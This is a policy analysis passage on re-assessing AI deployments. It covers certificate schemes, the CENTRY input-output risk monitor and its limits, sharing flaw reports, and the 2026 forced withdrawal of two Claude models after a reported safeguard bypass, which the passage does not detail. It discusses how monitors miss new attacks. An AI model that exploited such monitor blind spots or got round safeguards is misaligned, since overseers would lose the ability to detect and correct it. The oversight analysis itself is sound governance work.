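Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a digitally signed certificate that covers one deployment in one setting and carries an expiry date and a revocation status. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check automatically whether the approval is still valid, which a paper certificate cannot show. An assessment would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and professional norms, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. Every score would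 have to reach a threshold set for that country and use, so a good score for control could not make up for poor records.

The authorities could revoke or suspend a certificate if a serious incident occurred, evidence turned out to be false, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators changed the thresholds. A newly published attack is not one of these grounds. A regulator could respond to one by raising a threshold, but that would affect every system in the category, including those the attack does not work on.

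Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover systems without a valid certificate. This works only if insurers are otherwise willing to cover AI, because a company without that coverage has none to lose. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some insurers are asking governments for permission to exclude AI from their policies.

The proposal is a blueprint, and its decision rule needs correcting. It defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm but approves a deployment if every score is at or above its threshold, so, taken literally, a more dangerous system would pass more easily. Saparning also predicts that whoever runs the scheme will benefit from regulatory lock-in and "economic rents", meaning profits from controlling something that everybody needs. Hospitals and small providers would pay for this, though the blueprint presents it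 as a strategic advantage.

### Continuous estimation

A provider could try to estimate a system's risk continuously instead of deciding when to reassess it. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a monitor that receives only a system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next interaction and uses the difference between the prediction and what happens to update its estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. If an estimate exceeds its limit, the monitor can restrict the component it identifies as the likely source. It does not need the model's parameters, so an outside body could in principle run it.

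In their invented example, an assistant answers clinicians' questions about medicines. It usually answers cautiously, and the monitor assigns only a 4% probability to a confident answer without sources or a suggestion of further review. When such an answer appears, the monitor computes its "surprise" as −ln(0.04) ≈ 3.2, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.5. The alarm means the answer is unusual for this assistant, not that it is wrong. The monitor then estimates whether a poor data source is a likely cause.

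Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees, but each depends on strong assumptions. One guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, all three risks will stay within their limits over a given number of future steps. To get 95% confidence over 100 steps, the simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of a violation equally among the 300 combinations of risk and step, which leaves 1 in 6,000 for each. The monitor's estimates must be accurate at that level. By the rule of three, confirming a probability that low would take about 18,000 trials without a violation, and the true risks cannot be observed directly.

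Another theorem bounds how long the monitor takes to raise its estimate above the limit after a lasting change. The theorem assumes that the monitor has the size of the change from the moment it happens, but a provider facing an unknown attack lacks this information.

The theorem on false alarms is more useful for planning. If the monitor's estimate varies around a normal level in the assumed way, and the alarm threshold is m standard deviations above that level, the share of checks that raise a false alarm is at most

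½ × exp(−m²/2).

If the monitor checks every hour, a threshold of m = 3 allows up to 49 false alarms a year, and m = 4 allows one or two. But the higher threshold makes the monitor slower to react to a real problem.

No threshold helps with threats that have not yet reached the system. Suppose someone publishes the CV trick on 6 March, but no applicant uses it on a particular retailer's tool until 20 March. The risk rises on 6 March, but for two weeks the tool's inputs and outputs look the same as before, so a monitor that uses only this data has no basis for raising its estimate. Banerjee and Raju deliberately leave deployment context, external tools and other AI systems out of their basic model, though they say others could add them. Even with those additions, someone would have to supply information about attacks elsewhere.

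Continuous estimation is therefore better suited to data drift and failing components than to new knowledge among attackers. It also requires past cases that link unusual behaviour to its causes, and experts to judge how harmful each outcome was. Banerjee and Raju propose testing the monitor by degrading one component at a time and checking whether the right estimate rises. That would be a sensible first experiment, since the numbers in their example are only illustrative.

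### Sharing reports of flaws

Outside reports can reveal weaknesses that monitoring a single system would miss. In a shared scheme, anyone who finds a weakness reports it to a common contact point, which alerts every provider whose system may have the same problem. If 20 products use the same model, one report can save their providers from having to find the weakness separately. Providers can also act before anyone is harmed, whereas the AI Act's incident reports usually come after harm has occurred.

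Researchers may not report weaknesses they find if they fear a lawsuit or losing their account for testing a product without permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, meaning legal protection for good-faith research, provided the researchers follow established good practice. The protection costs little public money, but a scheme also needs staff to sort real weaknesses from odd answers.

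Sharing a report also creates a risk that it will leak. If a report goes to 50 companies and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it before the repair, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Early reports should therefore go only to those who can fix the flaw or protect people from it. Everyone else can wait until a repair is available, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

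### The forced withdrawal of two models

The most drastic response to a newly found weakness is to withdraw the system, as happened with two leading models in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

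The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted by IAPP described the export controls as a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

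Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. The bypass Anthropic had seen was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a bypass that worked broadly. Anthropic also said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence, a problem that a proper reporting scheme could have avoided.

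Both accounts attribute the order to a newly reported weakness in an unaltered model, so in that respect the case fits time-variant risk. But the people known to have found the bypass took it to the government, not to criminals, so the estimated risk rose while the actual risk may have changed little. The government and Anthropic were also already in conflict, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, which was challenging that in court. The case is therefore poor evidence on when a withdrawal is justified, though it is better evidence on how one works.

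It took 18 days to restore the models after they were switched off within hours. Commerce first let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The fix was a single filter aimed at the reported technique, which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed before the controls ended (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). Anthropic said that the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Free Press Journal.

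The shutdown stopped every use of both models, yet a filter for one technique was enough to end it. A narrower order might have achieved the same result with far less disruption, but nobody can know whether Anthropic would have built the filter as quickly without the shutdown.

The choice between withdrawal and milder measures depends on how much harm each prevents and what users lose. Withdrawing a service is worthwhile while the daily harm this prevents exceeds the service's daily value to its users. That harm excludes whatever attackers could do just as well with another model, which is why it mattered whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities. Suppose the service is worth €1 million a day and an older version without the flaw provides 90% of that value. Rolling back to the older version would cost users €100,000 a day, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than €100,000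 of harm a day, whereas a complete shutdown would have to prevent more than €1 million. A provider can roll back only if it has kept the older version ready and checked it against current attacks. Neither withdrawal nor rollback works for open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall them.

### Objections to repeated assessment

Companies need to know whether they can keep selling a product that has passed its assessment. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over any narrow bypass of its safeguards would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. That is plausible, because testers have often defeated such safeguards.

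This is a good argument against vague triggers, but a weaker one against triggers in general. A regulator can publish in advance which events require a check, how long the provider has to respond, and which results lead to a restriction. *Frontier AI Auditing* would also let companies correct factual errors before the auditor reaches a conclusion. The US government, by contrast, finished a framework for advanced models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Published rules would still leave some uncertainty, because no list can include attacks that nobody has imagined.

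A shortage of assessors is harder to overcome. A thousand systems with four-year certificates need 250 assessments a year, but would need about 1,580 at the 7.6-month interval in the example. European notified bodies for medical devices already had long queues in 2023, and experts on advanced AI are even scarcer than medical device assessors. Many of these experts hold shares in the companies they would have to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from owning such shares but let others with a stake contribute if they disclose it. Narrow checks after specific events would save more expert time than any change to the shareholding rules, because a team could retest one safeguard without reviewing the rest of the file.

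Small firms would spend a larger share of their revenue on assessments. Suppose a provider with €50 million in revenue faces the costs in the example, and a provider with €500,000 in revenue has a system that does a hundredth of the harm. The formula gives the small firm a much longer interval between assessments, 6.3 years. It would spend about €6,300 a year, or 1.3% of its revenue, compared with €63,000, or 0.13%, for the large firm. The share is higher because the best level of spending is proportional to the square root of the harm, so the small firm spends a tenth as much on a hundredth of the revenue.

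Sharing the work can reduce the cost. If 50 small providers build on the same model, its supplier could test the model against a new attack once for €40,000, or €800 per provider. Each provider would still have to check its own connections and settings. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a firm with five employees can sell a recruitment tool that ranks a million applicants. The interval between assessments should depend on how many people the system affects and how badly.

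Frequent alarms can cost money, and staff who have investigated 40 irrelevant reports may ignore the 41st. A cheap first check reduces this problem. If an engineer runs a €500 automated test on each of 50 alerts in a year, the first stage costs €25,000. If four of those alerts then need a €10,000 check each, the total is €65,000. This is about half the cost of the best calendar in the example, but it excludes the cost of watching and the remaining harm. The automated test must include variants of the new attack, not just the published version.

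Repeated assessments can also turn approval into a formality. An assessor who has passed the same system five times expects to pass it again, and a provider learns which documents satisfy the assessor. Payment makes this worse, because the assessor hopes to get next year's contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a "checkbox exercise" and recommends letting auditors choose their own tests instead of just confirming the company's. It also recommends an independent body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board the US set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. This body could check whether assessments still work by having providers plant known weaknesses in test copies of their systems. If assessors find 18 of 20 planted weaknesses in the first year but only 9 of 20 in the fourth, their approval has lost much of its value, even if every system still passes.
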